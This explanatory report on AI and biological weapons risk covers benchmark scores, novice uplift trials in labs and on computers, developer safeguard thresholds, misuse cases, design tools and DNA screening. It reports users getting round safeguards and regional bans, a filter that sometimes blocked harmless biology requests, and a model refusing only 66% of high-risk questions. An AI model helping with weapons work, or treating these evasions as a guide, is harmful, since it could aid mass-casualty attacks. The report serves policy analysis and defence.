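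SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-5.5 and found that it was the second model to beat every expert, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many experts answer only part of a SecureBio test, which makes it harder to beat them all, because someone can score high on a few questions by luck. On a harder test of very rare knowledge, the only expert who did better than GPT-5.5 had answered two questions.

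Small differences in score between the newest models mean little. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Claude Opus 5 fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5 rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. The highest score a model can fairly reach may be below 100%, because SecureBio has noticed questions on which AI models consistently disagree with the experts' answers.

### Do people do better with AI?

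A model's high score doesn't show that a person can get equally good help from it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets where a comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

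The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. Despite the models' safeguards, almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information that someone could misuse.

Writing a plan is closer to what an attacker would have to do, because it requires getting many steps right and in order. In a 2023 experiment, attack plans written with AI were not significantly better than plans written with the internet alone. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes similar trials that Anthropic ran with newer models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts gave much higher scores to the plans written with Claude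 4 models, especially Opus 4, and found far fewer critical failures in them.

In a more detailed trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background had 16 hours to write complete laboratory instructions for a difficult, published virology procedure. Graders scored the instructions on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

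| Who wrote the instructions | Number of people or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet. But nobody wrote a complete set of instructions, and even the best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. The groups were small, so differences between them may be partly luck. The biologists with Opus 4.6 did worse than those with the older Opus 4.5, although they had to fit their 16 hours into three days instead of four.

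Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical failures would be notable. Even at an average of 1.8, most plans would be unworkable if the failures were independent. With a 10% chance of each failure, the chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.9 to the 18th power, or about 15%. At the Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3, the chance would be below 1%. Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true chances could be higher, but a plan can improve a lot and still be very likely to fail.

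Someone with perfect instructions for a biological weapon would still have to get the materials and do the work, which Anthropic says is hard even for experts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial in a real laboratory, suggests that strong results on knowledge tests may overestimate how much AI helps with laboratory work.

AI may be more useful to people who already have expertise. In another of Anthropic's April trials, ten biologists without weapons expertise used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic attack. Graders found no plan that both relied heavily on the model's help and was likely to work. Specialists in virology or weapons defence mostly produced plans that they judged to have only narrow gaps, but closing those gaps still required substantial expertise. Several said the model helped most with the subjects they knew least about, and one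 pointed out that people are also worst at spotting errors in those subjects.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than its earlier models had. The new model had scored better on tests, so the company "could no longer confidently rule out" that it would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. The safeguards include software that checks requests and answers in real time and blocks a narrow range of dangerous content.

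OpenAI made a similar decision later that year, which it called precautionary. It treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, defined as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. It did the same for GPT-5.

The results behind these decisions were uncertain. If a model fails questions that any biology student could answer, the developer can reasonably rule out that the model would be of serious help to an attacker. If novices could complete dangerous work with the model and similar novices could not without it, that would be good evidence of danger. In 2025, models did very well on written tests, but nobody had shown that they enabled novices to do the real work.

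A developer that follows the "cannot rule out" rule adds safeguards in this situation as if the danger were real. The argument for this is that leaving out necessary safeguards would do much more harm than adding unnecessary ones. Suppose safeguards cost a company $50 million and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. They would prevent an average of $1 billion in losses, even though they would probably turn out to be unnecessary. The argument is weak in that nobody knows the real probability. Anthropic acknowledges that its own staff disagree about the size of the risk.

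The rule requires a developer to keep the safeguards until better evidence shows that they are unnecessary. It doesn't require the developer to withhold the model or claim that a novice could use it to make a weapon. Evidence that safeguards are unnecessary is harder to get as models improve. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was generally more capable than models it had already treated as crossing the novice threshold, so it applied similar protections again.

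One drawback is that once the safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to find out whether the danger is real. Anthropic says it may then spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. That makes sense when a company is deciding what to do with one product, but governments also need to know how dangerous a similar model would be without safeguards.

OpenAI's decisions about hacking show the difference between being unable to rule out a dangerous capability and finding that a model has it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" hacking capabilities, its highest rating. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold". On biology, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said in July that the company was "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High. OpenAI kept that rating and the same safeguards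 for the versions it released in August.

### Could a model replace a leading specialist?

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, make or obtain, and then use, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. A model crosses CB-2, which covers new kinds of weapon, if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

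Anthropic has treated its strongest models as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and said that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Despite deciding that the model had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic restricted access to some biological research capabilities, and it did the same for Mythos 5.1.

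The September system card for Mythos 5.1 gives Anthropic's reasons for deciding that the model had not crossed CB-2. The model rarely produced new ideas, assessed plans too optimistically, and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. It also tended to develop whatever idea the user suggested instead of questioning it. Biology experts gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. Chemistry experts disagreed sharply, with two comparing it to a knowledgeable specialist and a third giving it 0.

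Another exercise in the same card suggests that the gap between specialists and other scientists is narrowing. Teams of biologists and AI experts planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell which teams included a plant disease specialist, and the best team without one beat a specialist team on every measure. No team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show how much of this was due to the model, though seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it.

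Anthropic decided in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's estimate that reproducing participants' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Participants had 16 hours, so the time saved was large, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but complains that the company doesn't say what score would have changed it.

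Anthropic has also changed the definition of CB-2. Under the April definition, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" expert-backed teams and others develop weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, many models already met this definition because they made such teams more productive. The new definition is clearer, but outsiders have good reason to scrutinize a company that rewrites a threshold its models are approaching.

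### What the safeguards cost

Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use it, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

When Fable 5 launched in June, it passed questions on some topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes affected harmless requests. It could happen much more often for a biologist. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the company cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but continued to restrict subjects such as virology and toxicology.

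A model that blocks fewer requests can also let through more of the dangerous ones. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model answered 99% of safe biology questions but refused only 66% of high-risk ones. The best systems refuse over 90% of high-risk questions.

### Are the tests measuring the right thing?

A model could score well by recalling published text. SecureBio reduced this problem by removing questions that people could answer with a web search, but a model may still have seen the answer in pieces. Anthropic therefore also used unpublished data from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. Mythos 5.1 had to learn from measurements of some genetic sequences and predict the results for others. Its average score was above the 90th percentile of the 57 specialists who had tried the task. Recall can't explain that result, but the task tests one narrow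 skill.

Even a test of real understanding may be weak evidence about attacks. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which includes results from the virology test, notes that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026), who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviews how far such evaluations are from estimating real-world risk. Test developers accept part of this criticism. In *SecureBio AI*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026) describe a shift from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it makes people more capable of harm. Anthropic plans to drop one of its automated tests because it doubts that designs with passing scores would work in reality.

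Many of the results also come from interested parties. Anthropic chose the tasks and set the thresholds for its own trials, and outsiders can't check the grading. The virology scores are easier to trust because SecureBio tests models from nine companies in the same way and publishes the results. However, SecureBio has taken a position on the issue, arguing that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most likely to lead to mass harm.

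Finally, much of the information is already public. Anthropic replies that the internet is full of contradictory advice and that a website can't help someone who gets stuck. Its trials support this, because people with only the internet wrote worse plans. The difference might be smaller for an attacker with months to read instead of two days. Blocking an answer leaves the original papers online, so safeguards mainly withhold help that papers can't give, such as working out why an experiment failed.

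## Does AI help beginners do laboratory work?

In the largest trial so far, beginners with AI were no more likely than beginners with only the internet to complete a series of difficult laboratory tasks. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and so few people succeeded in either group that it could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. A later study of the same participants found that many of those with AI had chosen the wrong materials or method, mistakes that better advice might have prevented.

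### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes 153 participants, all with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques and most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the software that normally screens for dangerous requests.

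Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, about four weeks of full-time work. The tasks modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used low-risk materials and did not form one real procedure. Participants had three core tasks, a warm-up and an extra task. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which supplies they needed. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each person was in.

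The researchers blocked AI on the comparison group's devices and network, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change any of the conclusions.

### What the trial found

Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. The table shows the share of each group that succeeded, counting dropouts as failures.

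| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Core: growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Core: assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Core: producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
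| Extra: measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but every confidence interval includes zero. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference.

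That last result needs some caution. Removing people who dropped out can make the groups less comparable, because AI may have affected who stayed. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of five independent tasks, there would be a 23% chance of at least one statistically significant result.

The researchers also broke the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. (Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, counts 16 of 17.) This is weaker evidence than 21 wins in 22 coin tosses, because the steps are not independent. A participant in the AI group who starts a task early and gets far with it adds to the group's lead at every step they complete. Still, AI seems to have helped people get started and make progress, even if it did not help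 more of them finish.

### What size of effect could the trial have missed?

So few people succeeded that chance could have reversed the main result. If two more people with AI had completed the core tasks, the AI group would have had the higher success rate, at 7.8% to 6.6%.

The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. The researchers calculated afterwards that a trial like theirs would miss a real increase from 6.6% to about 12% in 64% of cases, and an increase to about 17% in 27% of cases.

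The trial was this insensitive because the tasks were much harder for novices than expected. The researchers chose the number of participants assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The trial is good evidence against a gain that large, since the upper end of the confidence interval for the difference is about 7 percentage points.

To get a more precise estimate, the researchers pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggested that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. The best guess is a modest benefit, but the pooled estimate gives tasks that matter less to an attacker, such as measuring liquids, the same weight as the others.

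Outside experts had also expected AI to help more than it did. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it.

The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That small change seems about right, because the trial suggested that a very large benefit from mid-2025 models was unlikely but did not rule out a moderate one.

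### Where people with AI went wrong

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks to find out why people failed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task, the only one where the AI group did worse. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right materials from a collection and pick a suitable method. They could do all of this on a computer, so AI should be most useful for this kind of problem.

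The original analysis suggested that choosing the materials was easy. Of the 60 people with AI who requested any, 56 appeared to have requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded, so the other 44 seemed to have failed during the hands-on work, apparently because they lacked practical skill.

According to the notebooks, however, many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore classified people by what they actually used in their last attempt. The result is a funnel, in which each stage includes only the people who got through the previous one.

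| Stage | People left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Had access to AI | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

Of the 77 people with AI, 16% succeeded. The rate was 20% among the 60 who requested materials and 41% among the 29 whose choices could have worked. The 16% rate is the right measure of how often novices with AI succeeded at this task. The 41% rate is a better guide to how hard the hands-on part was, because the other 48 people could not have succeeded however well they did it.

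A driving test would have the same problem if half the drivers had the wrong address. Many would fail to arrive, but that would be weak evidence of how well they could drive.

In the original analysis, hands-on work seemed to account for 44 of the 65 failures. In the funnel analysis, it accounts for 17, while 31 people made a choice that could not have worked and 17 never requested materials. The conversations showed that the models often gave wrong advice, which probably led to at least some of the bad choices.

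### Would better models have helped?

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and are better at handling badly worded questions. They suggest that a new trial could therefore find more uplift, which is a reasonable prediction, although the funnel does not prove it.

The 29 people who made workable choices may have been more careful or more talented than the others. If the 31 people who chose wrongly had received perfect advice and then matched the 29's success rate of 41%, about 13 more people would have succeeded, doubling the overall rate to about 32%. If they were clumsier and succeeded only 10% of the time with that advice, about three more would have succeeded, raising the overall rate to about 19%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know how those people would have done. The 41% is also uncertain, because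 with only 29 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%.

Judging people by their last attempt may also hide some hands-on failures. Someone might choose the right materials, make a mistake at the bench, wrongly blame the materials and switch to different ones. The funnel would record this as a bad choice of materials, although the original problem was practical skill.

The published funnel also covers only people with AI. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at the same task without AI. A funnel for them would show whether they chose better, worked better with their hands, or both. In the original paper, people with AI requested their first materials sooner, but the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates, so the models seem to have made people faster but not more accurate.

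To benefit from better advice, novices would also have to ask for it, understand it and follow it. Participants with AI sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image, even though a photo can help a model work out what has gone wrong. Those who used AI more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

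Finally, the DNA task was only one of the three core tasks, so fixing it would raise the number of people who completed all three only if those people could also do the other two.

### Is practical skill a strong barrier?

The trial became evidence in an older dispute about tacit knowledge. One side thinks that a lack of practical skill will stop most would-be attackers, however good their instructions are. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentoring, not from reading, because delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and recognising how things should look or feel. If this is right, a novice will be unable to do the laboratory work even with a model that answers every question correctly.

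In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak take the opposing view. They argue that the term “tacit knowledge” groups skills that take days to learn with skills that take years.

| Skill | Time to learn, as estimated by Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
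| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different conditions | Months to years |
| Explaining a failure that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom of the table are real barriers, but argue that the simplest forms of biological misuse need only the basic skills, which are well documented, quick to learn and often forgiving of mistakes. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition to engineer living things.

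Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory skills, but not that they can learn them alone. Students have teachers who notice mistakes and working laboratories to practise in. The claim that basic skills are enough matters more, but outsiders can't easily check it, because defending it fully would require describing how to cause harm.

Both sides can find support in the Active Site trial. More than half of the people with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was expected to be hard for novices because it depends on keeping everything sterile and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any AI model, which suggests that people can pick up some tacit knowledge from videos.

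On the other hand, fewer than 7% of the internet group completed all three core tasks, even with a well-stocked laboratory. The forecasts give another reason to doubt that the work is easy. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, which was less accurate than the forecasts of the biosecurity experts and the professional-standard forecasters, though with only 17 virologists this may be chance. But people who learned a skill long ago often forget how hard it was, and Jia and colleagues, who draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, could be underestimating the difficulty for the same reason.

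The trial's short length supports SecureBio's position. Participants had the equivalent of four working weeks, but Jia and colleagues themselves estimate that some of the necessary skills take months to learn. A determined person could practise for a year. The low success rate is therefore better evidence that novices can't learn these skills quickly than that they can't learn them at all.

The funnel also weakens the case that practical skill is a strong barrier, because a lack of skill caused fewer of the failures on the DNA task than it first seemed to. Some barrier remains, since 17 of the 29 people who made workable choices still failed. The funnel is not fully independent support for SecureBio's essay, because SecureBio helped produce both and Mak is an author of each.

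How much AI helps novices depends partly on how hard practical skills are to learn, which is disputed. If they are easy to learn, novices mainly lack good advice and better models could make a large difference, but better text will help less if the skills are hard. The trial's researchers think novices may need tools that teach by demonstration, such as augmented reality, which can display guidance over a person's view of the bench. The difficulty probably also varies between tasks, as it did in the trial, where most people could grow cells but few could do the other tasks.

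### Other trials with novices

The closest comparison is a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Employees with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a particular protein, using either an AI reasoning model or only the internet. The study found no statistically significant difference between the two groups, but it had only ten participants, so it adds little to Active Site's result.

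Trials on a computer have found much clearer gains. In the trial that Scale AI ran with SecureBio and university researchers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as those without it. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that accuracy rose only from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most answers wrong. But the questions were very hard, even for specialists. The gain of 12 percentage points is also above the upper end of the Active Site confidence interval for the three core tasks.

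*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, concludes from these two trials that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.

Both trials used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Their results may differ more because of how people put the problem to the model than because of whether the work was digital or physical. That distinction can't be the whole explanation, since many people in the laboratory trial went wrong on a step they could have done entirely on a computer. A test question usually contains the information needed to answer it, but novices in the laboratory had to work out what the problem was, decide what to tell the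 model, and notice when its answer was wrong.

There is little evidence on novices using newer models. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a trial of its model Beam in *Beam Model Technical Report*. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. None did laboratory work. Graders checked each plan for 14 features it would need to work. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift.

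Comparing the trial's two groups can't support that conclusion, because both had AI. If both models had helped a great deal, the groups could still have scored about the same. Low scores for the plans would be some reassurance, but they would not show how much worse people would have done without AI. Reflection also acknowledges that the sample was small and that one participant's result was very different from the rest. The comparison is better suited to the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would give novices more help than they could get from Kimi K3.

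Tests of models alone can suggest where AI might become more useful in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November, introduces 100 tasks that require a model to interpret raw results from routine experiments, including failed experiments and unclear images. These tasks are closer than most exam questions to the problems novices faced in the Active Site trial, though a novice would still have to describe the failed experiment well and carry out the fix.

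When Rodriguez and colleagues published their study in November, they described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of running some. After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected that if Active Site repeated its trial, only 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated AI the first time and may have overcorrected. A small change would be just as hard to detect in a repeat with the same number of people, so the trial would need more participants or tasks that more of them can finish.

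A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger problem than the cost, which was $1.9 million for this one. Four people worked on it for more than a year, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was under way. The co-author proposes running a large trial about every six months to check whether faster tests of models are still a good guide. That schedule would suit models whose safeguards a company can strengthen after release, but a trial of an open-weight model would have to come before release.

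## What stands between AI advice and a biological attack?

AI can supply some of the knowledge needed for a biological attack, but an attacker also needs materials, practical skill and a way to avoid getting caught. Nobody has publicly reported a biological attack that involved AI. The closest evidence from real use is five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help either medicine or a weapons programme.

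### Six barriers

An attacker must first want to kill people indiscriminately, which few people do. They then have to obtain materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work, produce the agent in quantity and deliver it, all without being discovered.

AI advice seems most likely to lower the skill barrier. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers this the most immediate risk, because chatbots and open-source biological tools can help people search the literature and work out what went wrong. How far advice can replace practice is disputed, and the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit for novices. AI might also help with production and delivery, but the published laboratory trials didn't test either. Bengio and colleagues point out that researchers who study such questions risk breaking national security laws or weapons treaties, and that governments often classify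 the relevant data.

AI helps less with obtaining materials, since a chatbot can't supply a regulated substance. Using a commercial chatbot can even make an attacker more likely to be discovered, because the company may be able to read a record of the conversation. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home leaves no such record.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained staff, but its attempted biological attacks in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. This was one group working long before modern AI, so its failure is only weak evidence about what a similar group could do today.

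An attacker has to get past every barrier, so lowering one or two can greatly increase the chance of success and still leave it small. Suppose someone with the intent has a 20% chance of getting past each of the other five barriers. Their overall chance is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 0.03%. If AI raises the chance to 60% at two barriers, the overall chance becomes about 0.3%, nine times as high. With ten such people, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 0.3% to about 3%, which would be alarming if a success could kill thousands.

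These numbers are invented, and real barriers are not independent. A trained microbiologist would probably find several of them easier than a beginner would.

### Anthropic's five biology cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes five cases of biological research that the company considered worrying. Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. All of the researchers had got round the company's ban on use from certain countries.

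| Who used Claude | Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of an unauthorised service for life scientists | Grant application for work that would make a virus spread more easily, planned at a military institute | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Safeguards blocked the application; Claude later helped edit research documents |
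| A researcher in a credible institution | How an animal virus adapts to mammals | Early warning of a natural pandemic | A deliberate or accidental outbreak | Weaker models gave mostly clerical help |
| A customer of a reseller, applying for a state-linked laboratory | Grant application on how some viruses disable immune defences | Weakened viruses | Strengthened viruses | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
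| A state-supported researcher | A catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them | Painkillers and antidepressants | Incapacitating agents | Helped, largely without being blocked |
| A researcher in a national programme | Redesign of toxins | Medicines | Poisons | Helped, largely without being blocked |

Anthropic could not tell legitimate purposes from harmful ones because the same experiments can serve both. It described the users as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It considered the cases evidence that institutions linked to hostile states were using Claude for sensitive research, but not evidence of an imminent threat.

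Some details looked suspicious. The researcher in the national programme, for example, told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that scientists who hide their identity may be working on a secret weapons programme, or may simply want the best available tools for their careers. The viruses were existing public health threats, so studying them was not suspicious in itself. The involvement of a military institute isn't proof of weapons work either, since the US military also funds research on diseases that threaten its troops.

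To judge whether the research belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would want to see the scientists' publications and funding, their institutions' connections, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Chatbot conversations provide only a little of this. Even an honest answer from the scientist might be wrong. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work.

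Some press accounts claimed much more than the evidence supported. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* stated that researchers had used the models to develop biological weapons. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), an otherwise sceptical article by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, described the cases as people "already trying to use AI to do harm". Anthropic made neither claim. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that the company was not alleging harmful intent, but "blocked" in its headline is misleading. Claude's safeguards blocked the first grant application and restricted the animal-virus researcher to weaker models, but they let through most of the work in the other three cases.

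Anthropic banned the accounts when it found them and used the cases to improve its safeguards. It also told governments and other AI companies about the service for life scientists, whose operator regained access within days. In the two toxin cases, it banned the users for breaking its regional rules, so it didn't have to prove their purpose.

The company concluded that a filter can't reliably infer what a scientist intends, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it has verified. Verification would make anonymous use harder, but it would be less useful for establishing the purpose of the research, because a scientist at a respected institution could still be working, knowingly or not, for a weapons programme.

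Five cases also give little evidence of how common such research is. Anthropic separately reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and the company didn't say how many of the rest were worrying. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wrote in a LinkedIn post that Gounder quotes that Anthropic's efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires developers to check their models for such risks.

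### Biological design tools

Chatbots mostly give advice in words, while biological design tools predict or design molecules. Some of these design tools could help someone make a toxin or virus more harmful.

AI-generated designs still have to work in a laboratory, and Bengio and colleagues note that they often don't. Design tools have therefore mainly helped people who can already make and test the designs. In one success, researchers used AI to generate a heavily modified virus, but it infects only bacteria.

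AI agents may widen access to biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, reports that agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating them. A novice might then need less expertise to get a design, but would still have to physically make it.

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies of the danger. One is the Global Risk Index, which RAND produced with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains that the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories and selected 57 advanced ones for a closer look. They scored each tool on what it could contribute to misuse and how mature and available it was, then combined the scores.

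RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that each needed follow-up. Bengio and colleagues describe the 13 "Red" tools, 23% of the total, as having high misuse potential, and add that 61.5% of them, or eight tools, were fully open source.

These percentages don't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the 57 were chosen for being advanced. Availability also counted towards the score, so one would expect many of the Red tools to be open. The rating is a judgement about what a tool could contribute, and it doesn't show that anyone has misused one. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index doesn't name the 57 tools. This avoids giving attackers a list of tools to look for, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the ratings.

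The other study found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. The figure probably comes from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov report that the database covers more than 360 models and that fewer than 3% of them had safeguards such as restricted access or filtered training data.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* has since counted 1,196 models released after September 2024. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them, but over half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose chatbots. Among models other than these chatbots, the share was 1.4%.

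A low share isn't alarming in itself, because many of these models may have no serious harmful use. Whether the most dangerous tools have safeguards matters more, and neither percentage measures that. Epoch AI also didn't test whether the safeguards worked.

Restricting design tools is harder than restricting a commercial chatbot. Zakaria points out that developers in dozens of countries can build such tools with modest computing power, and that nobody can recall an open tool after its release. Existing AI rules concentrate on refusals and content filters, which suit a chatbot better than a program that designs proteins. Restrictions would also hinder researchers who use the same tools to develop drugs and vaccines.

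### Screening DNA orders

Scientists routinely order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers, who can check an order before they fill it. Screening software compares the order with DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the supplier checks who the customer is. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order the same DNA as an attacker, so when the software finds a match, the supplier has to find out more before deciding whether to fill the order.

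Screening catches some attackers when they try to turn a computer design into something physical, whether the design came from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. AI could weaken screening by producing harmful designs that the software may not recognize. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, found that recently updated screening software performed well on such designs, but argued that new methods were urgently needed.

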